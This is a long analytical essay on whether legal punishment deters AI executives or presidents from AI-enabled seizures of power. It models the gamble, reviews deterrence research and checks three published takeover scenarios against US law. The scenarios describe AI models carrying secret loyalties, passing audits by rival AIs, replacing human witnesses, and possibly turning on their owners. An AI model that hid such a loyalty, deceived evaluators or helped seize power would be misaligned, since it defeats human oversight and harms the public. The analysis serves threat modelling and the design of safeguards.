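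Modern datasets do little to fill the gap. Powell and Thyne count a coup only if it is overt and comes from the military or other "elites within the state apparatus", so they would omit a company's seizure of power, however successful. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and found that soldiers led most of them and civilians only a few. This is unsurprising, because few civilians, and hardly any chief executives, commanded troops in that period.

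Secrecy also distorts the figures. The Cline Center's count of 281 conspiracies includes only those that someone discovered and reported. It leaves out plots that the organisers quietly abandoned, and leaders who gained control of courts or security services without an event that researchers could date. This matters more for AI executives, because a military coup is visible once it begins, whereas a secret loyalty inserted into an AI system might go unnoticed for years. A company leader who had already inserted one would not appear in any of these datasets.

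## Whether the threat of punishment changes the decision to seize power

Records of punishment cannot show how many people the threat deterred, because someone who considers seizing power and drops the idea usually leaves no trace. A simple model can still show how much difference the threat could make, by treating a seizure of power as a gamble and calculating what odds a self-interested person would accept.

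### A model of the gamble

Suppose an AI executive thinks that an attempt would succeed with probability p. Ruling the country would be worth V to her. Failure would cost her F, which includes prison and the loss of her job and fortune, and going on with her present life is worth W. Success brings no punishment, because the winner controls the courts. She tries if

pV − (1 − p)F > W

so her chance of success has to exceed the threshold

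p* = (W + F) / (V + F)

The top of the fraction is how much worse off she would be after failing than if she had never tried. The bottom is how much better off she would be after winning than after failing. The table applies the formula to three people, using invented numbers.

| Person | W | F | Chance needed if V = 100 | Chance needed if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI executive | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2.9% |
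| Head of state with legal protection | 10 | 5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Head of state who expects prison after leaving office | −10 | 20 | 8% | 1.0% |

If power is worth 100, the executive needs at least a 25 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, while the protected leader needs only about 14 per cent. The law therefore makes her harder to tempt, but it affects whether she tries only if the real chance of success lies between those two figures, because neither would try at worse odds and both would at better ones.

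If power is worth 1,000, that range shrinks to between 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, and the legal difference hardly matters. AI could plausibly make power worth more, since a ruler with an automated army and workforce would depend on nobody. To bring the executive's threshold back to 25 per cent, her loss from failure would have to rise to 320, sixteen times what it was before. Treason already carries the death penalty under American law, so legislators have little room to make failure worse.

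The leader who expects prison if he steps down would accept the lowest odds of success when deciding whether to attempt a coup. Failure would be as bad for him as for the executive, but only slightly worse than stepping down. If stepping down were as bad as failing, he would try however poor his chances were. The threat of prison for earlier crimes can therefore encourage a coup, even though the threat of prison for attempting one discourages it.

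### Being caught while preparing

The model's most important omission is the chance that somebody stops the executive before she is ready. If that chance is q, and being caught is as bad for her as a failed attempt, the chance of winning she needs rises from p* to p*/(1 − q), because she must first escape notice. If investigators have an even chance of catching her, the executive who values power at 100 needs a 50 per cent chance of winning instead of 25. If their chance of catching her is above 75 per cent, she should not begin even if she would be certain to win once ready.

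Detection also helps deter someone who wants power very badly. If power is worth 1,000, a 90 per cent chance of being caught raises the executive's threshold from 2.9 to 29 per cent. Making failure sixteen times worse would raise it slightly less.

This deters her only if she would lose something by being caught. If her preparations were legal and she could simply return to her present life, the threshold would go back to 25 per cent, whatever the chance of detection. Discovery would still stop the plan, but the prospect of discovery would not deter her from starting. The criminal law may not cover a secret loyalty that never leaves the company, though the threat of dismissal by the board could provide some deterrence.

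The model also assumes that people know their chances, but plotters can be badly wrong about them. It leaves out the reasons someone might dislike the alternative to seizing power. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the head of a government AI project builds a secret loyalty into the AI because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. A person who believes that somebody worse is about to take control has a low W for reasons unrelated to law. Many others would hate to rule by force and would not try to seize power at any odds.

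### What deters ordinary offenders

Research on ordinary crime is consistent with the model on detection. In his review *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He adds that making a long sentence longer has little deterrent effect, possibly none.

He relies on five studies that he considers convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly encouraged people with unpaid court fines to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar offenders with one such conviction. But longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely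 changed when people turned 18 and became liable to much harsher adult punishment. In a national survey, young men expected a higher risk of jail at the age of adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

This may not apply to the head of an AI company. Most of these offenders were young or poor, and many probably acted on impulse. An executive planning to seize power would have time to think and excellent advisers, so she might pay more attention to a statute than they did.

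Nagin's explanation of why certainty matters may apply even more strongly to a chief executive. A person can lose friends, work and social standing through an arrest alone, whatever the court later decides, and a chief executive has a great deal of standing to lose. But her chance of being caught and charged may be low. Ordinary police work will not reveal what she has trained a model to do, and even when prosecutors settle with a company over a crime, they usually charge no individual.

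Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, behind the likelihood of punishment and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, because a person facing prison may prefer to serve the sentence sooner. This disagreement hardly matters for a seizure of power, because if punishment is delayed until the executive has taken power, she escapes it.

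Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would try to seize power only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. If they are right, making success unlikely, for example by denying any one person unmonitored access to the strongest models, would prevent more attempts than longer prison sentences would.

### When leaders are afraid to leave

The prediction that fear of prison can encourage a seizure of power is easier to test on heads of state, because many have had to choose between leaving office and trying to stay. *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) examined presidents who reached term limits between 1960 and 2005. Their chances of keeping their wealth and immunity after leaving influenced whether they tried to stay, as did the value of the office in corrupt countries with large public sectors. In 2025 alone, presidents in six countries cleared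 the way to extend their time in office, according to Freedom House (2026).

Leaders' fears of punishment after leaving office can be realistic. *Executive Turnover and the Investigation of Former Leaders in New Democracies* (2020) reports that over a third of the elected leaders who left office between 1970 and 2011 have been investigated for wrongdoing.

War provides similar evidence. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders prolonged the First World War, even after they realised they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them after a defeat. Debs and Goemans formalised this idea in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. In their model, a leader makes more concessions for peace if the outcome has little effect on his hold on office and if losing office would not be very painful. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic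 government get into wars.

Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 showed other leaders that exile might no longer be safe, which allows a more direct test of the effect of prosecution. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, the leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. Krcmaric thinks this helps to explain why Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought until rebels killed him, whereas Idi Amin of Uganda had retired to a villa in Saudi Arabia.

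Krcmaric's comparison is fairly persuasive because it accounts for changes that affected all leaders after 1998, though it cannot rule out another change that affected only brutal ones. He also sees a benefit in the threat, because leaders who know they will lose the chance of a comfortable exile if they commit atrocities have a reason not to commit them. His later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, argues that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs conflicts. In the model's terms, the threat discourages leaders who are still innocent and makes guilty ones more desperate.

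Other research suggests that the danger is smaller in ordinary politics. *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future* (Lopez and Dancy, 2026) uses the largest global dataset of human-rights prosecutions of officials in their own countries' courts. The prosecutions were associated with polarisation and backlash but appeared to have little effect on democratic institutions. While the US Supreme Court was considering presidential immunity, scholars writing in The Hill reported little evidence that prosecutions make losing parties refuse to accept an election result.

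These findings do not necessarily contradict Krcmaric's. He studied rulers responsible for mass killings, many of whom were at war with people who wanted revenge. A president who expects a corruption trial, with good lawyers and a fair chance of acquittal, has much less reason to fight on. The average effect of prosecutions on democracy could also be small even if a few leaders reacted very dangerously.

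Some countries have reassured outgoing rulers by promising not to punish them. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) found that dictators who could impose a constitution that outlasted their rule were less likely to be punished severely. According to The Conversation's *Why many countries have prosecuted former leaders*, impunity kept Mexico stable in the 1990s by easing the ruling party's fears about leaving office, but corruption and organised crime flourished.

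Immunity can therefore make a head of state more or less dangerous, depending on what it covers. Immunity for an attempted coup reduces the penalty for failing. Immunity for ordinary official acts, if it continues after the leader retires, makes leaving more attractive, and in the invented example it accounts for the difference between the leader who needs 14 per cent and the one who needs 8. The best rule in the model would punish attempted coups severely and otherwise leave former leaders alone. South Korea punishes coups but also jails former presidents for other crimes, while the United States protects former presidents' official acts without clearly excluding coups. A country that adopted the model's rule would also have to accept, as Mexico did, that some corrupt leaders would go unpunished.

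### An executive facing ruin

An AI executive could come under the same pressure. Suppose she has misled investors, a prosecutor has found out, and she now expects to go to prison. Her W falls from 10 to −10, and with F at 20 and V at 100, her threshold drops from 25 to 8 per cent. The threat of prison would make her as willing to try to seize power as the frightened leader in the table.

There seems to be no research on whether the threat of punishment leads executives to try to seize power. The closest comparison may be with army officers after a lost war. Goemans points out that these officers often face the end of their careers, and that a coup gives them a chance to save them. But they still command soldiers, whereas an executive may lose access to the company's systems as soon as a scandal breaks, and with it the means to seize power.

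Executives whose companies break the law are seldom ruined completely. Most keep their liberty and much of their money, as Dennis Muilenburg of Boeing did. An executive who expects to pay a fine and retire rich has little reason to risk everything on a coup. Lenient punishment therefore weakens deterrence, but it also leaves fewer executives desperate enough to try to seize power.

An executive who does not fear prison might still seize power to stop the government from breaking up her company. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that has automated its workforce and built a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones and takes over the state. This hypothetical is not evidence that executives behave this way, but it illustrates a real weakness of slow legal action. An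 executive learns what she may lose long before anyone takes it from her, and she can keep control of the company's technology in the meantime, as Google's managers did throughout the search case.

If prosecuting an executive might provoke her to seize power, a judge could reduce the danger by restricting her control of the company's AI systems when the case begins, provided the law allowed it and the evidence was strong enough. Fear of provoking her is a poor reason to drop the case, since an executive who can frighten the government out of enforcing the law already has some of the government's power.

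### Deterring the people who help

The model so far covers only the person who would rule. The law can also stop her by deterring the people whose help she needs. They are usually easier to deter because they risk nearly as much for a much smaller reward. Suppose an engineer would gain 20 from helping a successful seizure, again with W at 10 and F at 20. The engineer would need a 75 per cent chance of success before helping, compared with 25 per cent for the executive.

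Each additional helper also makes discovery more likely. If each person who knows the plan independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that everyone does so is 81 per cent with two people and about 35 per cent with ten. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one person's decision to talk affects the others, but a plotter would still want to involve as few people as possible.

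American law gives several of these people reasons to talk. Employees can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the SEC collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Lawyers who represent a listed company before the SEC must report evidence of serious wrongdoing to the company's top legal officer, and must go to the board if they get no adequate response. Directors and military officers risk personal liability if they knowingly go along with lawbreaking.

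Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first cartel member that confesses and meets its conditions, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Prosecutors can offer similar deals to people who plot against the state, but they have made no standing promise that an engineer involved in a plot could read about in advance.

It is hard to tell how much of the reluctance to join a coup comes from fear of the law. The Brazilian commanders who refused to help Bolsonaro may have feared prison, but they may also have thought the plan was wrong or would fail. These motives reinforce each other, because an officer who expects others to obey the law has reason to think the coup will fail, which makes joining more dangerous for him.

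A president can promise helpers pardons for federal crimes, which gives him an advantage over an executive in recruiting them. If such a promise reduced the engineer's loss in the event of failure from 20 to 5, she would need a 60 per cent chance of success instead of 75 per cent. But she would have to trust him to sign the pardon before anyone removed him from office.

### When AI does the helpers' work

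AI systems have no liberty or career to lose, so the threat of prosecution cannot deter them. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI therefore removes the legal deterrent, along with the chance that one of them will refuse. It also removes witnesses. Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody can currently build a private army in secret because it takes many people a long time. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, there would be no workers to report it.

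In the model, automation helps the plotter without changing any legal penalty. It lowers q because fewer people can give the plan away, and it raises p because fewer people can refuse at the critical moment.

Automation would help both an executive and a president, but they would pursue it differently. An executive can replace engineers with AI as an ordinary business decision, and shareholders may welcome the savings. A president who wanted to replace soldiers or civil servants would usually need funds from Congress and would have to do much of it in public. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who continues despite resignations and an outcry in the press. The executive's first steps attract little attention, while the president already has lawful command of the institutions he wants to automate.

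Before automation is complete, the prospect of it may make helpers harder to recruit. Davidson and colleagues warn that after a coup, a new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. An engineer who understood this would doubt any promise of a reward. If she expected to be no better off after a successful coup than if she had refused to help, any risk of failure would be enough to deter her. The executive cannot easily reassure her, because nobody could enforce the promise afterwards.

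Companies could replace some of the lost deterrence by making detection more likely. Davidson and colleagues recommend that they log how their staff use AI internally, review the logs for attempts to insert secret loyalties, and build security that holds even against senior executives. Logs would do little to deter an executive who could delete them, but one who knew that outsiders would read them would expect a high chance of detection even if no engineer was left to report her.

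### The objection from corporate governance

Even an executive who fears the law may be less accountable to the public than an elected leader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, became powerful enough to effectively govern the world. The essay argues that a government should run such a project, partly because corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested in that role.

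The argument depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys the chief executive, the likely result is autocracy. If it obeys the company's board and shareholders, the chief executive might outwit them, collude with them, or ignore them once she no longer needed them. Even if they controlled her, power would still belong to the largest shareholders, a small part of society. Democratic government, by contrast, has a long record of controlling political power and a much better claim to exercise it.

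The threshold model covers only a person who decides to break the law, but a company might become overwhelmingly powerful through entirely legal research and sales. Its chief executive would then never have to weigh prison against power. By the time she refused to obey a court, she might already be too strong for the court to punish, and her earlier exposure to shareholders' suits would have done nothing to protect the public.

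However, the objection is mostly about how bad company control would be, rather than how likely it is. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. The essay is a work-in-progress note with weakly held conclusions, and it is not independent of Davidson and colleagues' report, since Forethought published both.

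Putting an elected government in charge does not remove the problem either. A president can avoid answering to voters by ending fair elections, and the AI project would help him do it. Forethought recognises this and prefers a coalition of democratic countries, in which other members could oppose a government that became authoritarian. It also cites a survey in which 31 per cent of people in the countries most likely to join such a project said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. An elected leader answers to the public in a way that an AI executive does not, but only while enough voters, officials and soldiers insist on it.

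## Three seizure scenarios checked against the law

A legal power can stop a seizure of power only if somebody notices the relevant act in time to respond. Three published scenarios contain enough detail to check this step by step. Alex Kastner wrote one in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, about a chief executive who takes control without anyone realising. The other two, by Davidson and colleagues, describe a head of state who carries out a self-coup and a company that turns its factories to making weapons. The scenarios are fictional, so they can show where the law would apply but not how likely the events are. The tables below assume current American law.

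### The quiet takeover

Kastner's story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems do most of its programming. Its chief executive expects the government to push him aside once officials understand how powerful AI has become, so he decides to act first.

The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check afterwards what those goals are, and that one company has a commanding lead. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who cannot check a system's goals cannot easily know whether the training worked.

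| Act | Law it breaks | Who would have to notice | Who could respond | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027: he plans a secret loyalty with an AI system that keeps no record of their conversations | None | Nobody else knows | The board, if it had banned unrecorded use | Only with a rule already in place |
| August 2027: he misleads staff to get extra access, and AI systems build the loyalty into the next model | His duty of loyalty to the company; probably no federal crime | The staff he misled | The board, or a Delaware judge | Yes, for a few weeks |
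| Late 2027: he sits on a government oversight committee and hides the loyalty from it | The ban on false statements, if he lies to officials | The committee's experts | The president and prosecutors | Only if tests reveal the loyalty |
| Early 2028: the president gives his company its rivals' computing power | None by him, if he only lobbied for it | Rival companies | Judges and Congress | Yes, but they have no proof |
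| Late 2028: the armed forces adopt software that his AI has compromised | Fraud and defence-sabotage laws | Pentagon reviewers | Prosecutors and the armed forces | Probably not |
| From 2029: he advises a friendly president and gets loyal people appointed | None | The public | Congress and voters | No |

The law is strongest in August 2027. The board could dismiss him the same day without proving a crime, and he could not finish the plan without his access to the company's systems. He could contest the dismissal but not delay it. But the board would first have to learn of the plan, and in the story the few employees he approaches believe his explanation. They work on security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. California's protection for employees who raise concerns does not help, because these employees do not know there is anything to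 report.

Once the model is loyal to the chief executive, the usual legal remedies stop working. In the scenario, the government takes away his special access in late 2027 and lets a committee make the company's decisions by vote, which is about as much as a court or regulator could order. But the model is still loyal to him, and it is already designing its successor. Even arresting him would probably not change that. Officials would have to stop using the model, and they would need a very good reason to do so while they believed they were racing China.

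The law therefore stops mattering after August 2027 if no test can reveal the loyalty, or after early 2028 if a test can. In early 2028 the president uses the Defense Production Act to sideline the rival companies. The act lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so he would have a legal argument, though the rivals could sue. In the story, the rivals distrust OpenBrain and demand that their own AI systems examine its model. The government agrees, but by then the model is capable enough to pass, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy.

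A prosecutor would find little to charge in the political part of the story. The chief executive never uses force, so treason, rebellion and seditious conspiracy would not fit his conduct even after he controlled the country. Kastner compares him to a shogun who rules while the president, like a Japanese emperor, keeps the title.

In a scenario described in a footnote, an AI company's chief executive becomes president without an election, as Gerald Ford did in 1974. The vice-president resigns over a scandal, the president nominates the chief executive to fill the vacancy, and then the president also leaves office. If Congress confirmed the nomination, the succession would be lawful in form, and the former executive would gain a president's protection from prosecution.

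Kastner notes that the executive might have lied or broken the law in the past and might not want rival AI systems looking into it. Fear of prosecution would then give him another reason to get rid of the only companies able to check his model.

The AI Futures Project suggests another, non-legal deterrent. An AI that is loyal to the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him, so he would need extraordinary confidence in how he had trained it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a similar argument to Davidson. Davidson doubted that it would stop a company that already considered its AI safe enough to release, but he agreed that worry about the AI's real goals would make the company's leaders hesitate. Unlike criminal law, this deterrent works even if nobody discovers the plot.

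### The self-coup

In the self-coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, the head of state starts with an openly announced policy. In the table, he is an American president.

| Act | Law it breaks | Who would have to notice | Who could respond | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency | None if Congress agrees; otherwise he exceeds his powers | Everyone | The companies, judges and Congress | Yes, within weeks |
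| He gets sole access to its strongest systems | Probably none | Agency staff | Congress | Yes, if staff speak up |
| His party uses AI advice and messaging to win landslide victories | Little, unless staff campaign with public resources | Opponents and journalists | Courts and voters | Seldom before the vote |
| He watches the population and brings selective cases against opponents | Surveillance law and constitutional rights, in part | The people he targets | Judges, case by case | Sometimes |
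| He stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers | Computer-crime law, among others | Intelligence staff and outside experts | Congress, by impeachment | Probably not |
| He dissolves the legislature and installs his own | The Constitution | Everyone | Judges and the armed forces | Only if soldiers refuse to help him |

The law is strongest at the beginning, when the president takes over the companies. They would know at once that he had harmed them, so they could sue, and a judge could block his officials within weeks, as happened to Truman. Congress could also refuse to pay for the new agency, but it might well approve. Davidson and colleagues point out that a congressional commission has already called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If Congress passed a statute authorising the takeover, a lawsuit would pose little threat to the president.

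The president could then take the first three steps without personally breaking the law. The Hatch Act, which restricts campaigning by federal employees, exempts him. OpenBrain's chief executive, by contrast, has betrayed his company by the second step and has to deceive the government every time it relies on his model.

A president may not need all six steps. Davidson argued on AXRP that loyal military AI might be enough without a superhuman adviser, because the strategy is obvious. In this scenario, the president insists during a confrontation with China that military robots obey the commander in chief, and he wins the political fight over it. He then ignores one check on his power after another. If protesters gather, he orders the robots to send them home, an order soldiers might have refused. If Davidson is right about current law, the president may break no law until he defies a court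 or uses the robots unlawfully.

In the longer version, his most serious crime is the cyberattack. Investigators would have to prove who was responsible before the emergency powers had served their purpose. The US government discovered the SolarWinds intrusions into its own networks in December 2020 and took about four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service. In this scenario, the investigating agencies would answer to the culprit. If his AI systems carried out the attack, there might also be no human accomplice to confess.

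Congress could still impeach and remove him, but he would have weakened it before committing the crime most likely to justify removal. After the landslide elections, he would presumably have many more than the 34 senators he needs to block conviction. Once he declared the emergency, the law would matter only if soldiers and officials chose to follow it.

This route would at least start slowly. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how it could quickly give one group absolute control of the United States. Changing the Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and only about a third of the Senate faces election every two years. He thought a leader might take a shortcut, either by setting up a rival legislature and pressing judges to accept it, as happened in Venezuela, or by automating the army and then staging a military coup.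 Opponents would probably still have years to act, far longer than OpenBrain's board had, but they would have to resist a popular leader who could defend most of his measures as lawful.

### The company that arms itself

In the remaining scenario, the government tries to break up an automated company, and the chief executive responds by building an army of drones. The scenario involves no secret loyalty.

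| Act | Law it breaks | Who would have to notice | Who could respond | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces its staff with AI | None | Everyone | Congress, by passing a new law | Yes |
| It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots | None | Investors and local officials | Congress, and local officials who issue permits | Yes |
| The government asks a court to break it up | None at this step; the company may have broken antitrust law earlier | The chief executive learns of the case immediately | The judge | Not with a final ruling |
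| He orders the robots to make armed drones | Weapons law | Suppliers, inspectors or intelligence agencies | Police with a warrant | Only if they act within months |
| The drones attack military and government leaders | Laws against murder and rebellion, and probably treason | Everyone | The armed forces | Probably not |
| He declares himself acting head of state | The Constitution gives him no such power | Everyone | Whatever forces remain | No |

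The executive attempts the seizure in response to enforcement, and keeps control of the factories while the court decides. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company with such an industrial base might switch to making weapons within a few months, and that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup. If the case took as long as the one against Google's search business, the executive could finish arming years before a judge ordered him to sell anything.

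A judge can issue a search warrant without telling the suspect, but breaking up a company requires a trial, which the company has to know about. The Sherman Act lets a judge issue temporary orders before the final ruling, so on the day they sue, prosecutors could request inspectors in the factories and a limit on what the robots may produce. They would have to convince the judge that a company making lawful products was dangerous enough to justify these orders.

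Existing law is strongest when the factories start making weapons. Making an explosive weapon without registering it can bring ten years in prison, and the police could enter with a warrant the same day, which the executive could not lawfully prevent. Before then he may have committed no crime, and once the drones are ready it is too late to arrest him. The authorities therefore have only a few months to act, and the factories employ nobody who might report what is going on.

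Even this opportunity may not arise. The company might already make weapons for the armed forces, in which case it would have licences and a good explanation for its production lines. Or it might never need to make weapons. Davidson thinks the threat of switching production could be enough to let its leaders seize power, if everyone knew they could make the switch. An executive who made no threat and let officials realise this for themselves would be very hard to charge.

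For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want oversight to depend on what a factory could produce instead of what its owner says it is for. Inspectors would then arrive before the executive had anything to hide, and long before a lawsuit gave him a reason to fight.

This does not mean that the government should leave such companies alone. OpenBrain's chief executive also acts because he fears losing control to the government, although nobody has brought a case against him. Kastner cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and lost his security clearance in 1954. An ambitious executive can foresee such treatment even if nobody has sued him.

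### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose OpenBrain's chief executive held most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. The directors could still dismiss him in August 2027, but he could replace them and return. Dismissal would give them perhaps a few days to cut off his access and call the authorities. A Delaware judge could extend that time, but only if somebody brought evidence. In the factory scenario, voting control makes less difference, because shareholders who are becoming very rich are unlikely to object. Voting control could help against a self-coup. A president who wanted a company to drop its safeguards might persuade its investors to replace a chief executive who refused, but they could not replace one who controlled the votes.

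A stock-exchange listing would create more opportunities to catch OpenBrain's chief executive in a lie. If he told investors that no insider could tamper with the company's models, he might commit securities fraud months before he deceived the government. But a large listed company has 40 days after a quarter ends to file its report, so the report covering August 2027 would not be due until November, after the loyalty was in place. Listing would help more in the factory scenario, since a company raising trillions from the public has to describe what it is building. The government would learn about the factories earlier, but it would gain no new power to close them. In the self-coup, a listed company would have to tell investors about a government takeover, though not about classified details.

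The president's attitude matters more than either of these conditions. A hostile president might send investigators into OpenBrain early, but they would still need to know what to look for. He would also be the most likely to bring the suit that provokes the attack in the factory scenario. A friendly president might never sue, and the company would then keep growing unchecked.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a president might ally with a company and not enforce the weapons laws against it. Davidson agreed, and added that uncertainty about the law, and about how easily robots could become weapons, would make this easier. Such an alliance would remove federal prosecutors from the checks listed in the table, leaving Congress and the states. A state prosecutor could still bring charges, but would have few ways to inspect a company that the federal government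 was protecting. In a self-coup, federal prosecutors answer to the plotter from the start.

Placing outside evaluators inside the company would change Kastner's story the most. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to the models' internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. If OpenBrain had admitted them before July 2027, they could have objected to an AI system that kept no records, and the chief executive would have had to carry out the August training in front of people he did not employ. The AI Futures Project is fairly hopeful about such measures. It thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing unwanted goals of its own.

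Evaluators cannot arrest anyone, and the chief executive could send them away. But they could give the board or the police information to act on while the law is still useful, and sending them away would itself be a warning. They would help less in the other two scenarios. In a government agency they might answer to the president, unless Congress or the courts appointed them. At the industrial company they would learn what the AI could do, but someone else would have to inspect the factories.

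### What the published probabilities measure

The published estimates say little about any of these conditions, and they do not all measure the same event.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Condition | How legal exposure enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2% to 20% | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | AI systems do not take over themselves | It does not say |
| Davidson on AXRP | About 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route | None stated | Indirectly, through checks on executives |
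| Davidson on 80,000 Hours | Not confident that it is below 1% | A tiny group seizes control of the United States | None stated, though the interview mostly assumes that people can control AI | He does not say |

The range from 2 to 20 per cent reflects disagreement among members of the AI Futures Project, not a margin of error around an agreed figure. The estimates also assume that AI systems do not take over by themselves, which makes them higher than the overall probability. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of such a takeover would halve the range to between 1 and 10 per cent. The team says that the probability would rise if the estimates included small groups as well as single executives. It also considers a takeover by a chief executive less likely if alignment turns out to be hard, because the government would then probably have to slow development and supervise the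 companies closely.

Davidson explained roughly how he reached his 10 per cent. He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop extremely powerful AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as inserting a secret loyalty before better checks were in place, or that the plan would work. He suggested giving each of these two steps a 40 per cent chance, which makes 16 per cent for both. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company's leader or a president could attempt a coup.

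In this rough calculation, if fear of legal punishment cut the chance that an executive would take the extreme step from 40 to 30 per cent, the result would fall from 16 to 12 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile but much smaller than the disagreement within the AI Futures Project. Davidson, who thinks that few checks on executives work at present, made no such adjustment.

He told AXRP that China and Russia face a very large risk of an AI-enabled self-coup because their leaders have already completed much of the process. He thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less protected against elected leaders seizing power, and cites Hungary as a recent warning.

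Davidson sees arguments on both sides for the United States. A company's early access to the strongest AI may not be enough to control an army, because the armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems instead of one general model, and military reviewers looking for foreign sabotage might also find a hidden loyalty. This risk of being caught, which a president acting openly does not run, is the closest any of these estimates comes to including legal exposure. But he discusses only the chance of discovery and does not say how much the punishment afterwards would matter.

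He told 80,000 Hours that a seizure of the United States probably will not happen. His main reason, which is not a legal one, is that many people hold some power today, can see the danger coming and have an interest in preventing it. None of the three figures measures the risk from a president alone, so subtracting one from another cannot show whether a president or an AI executive is more likely to attempt a seizure.
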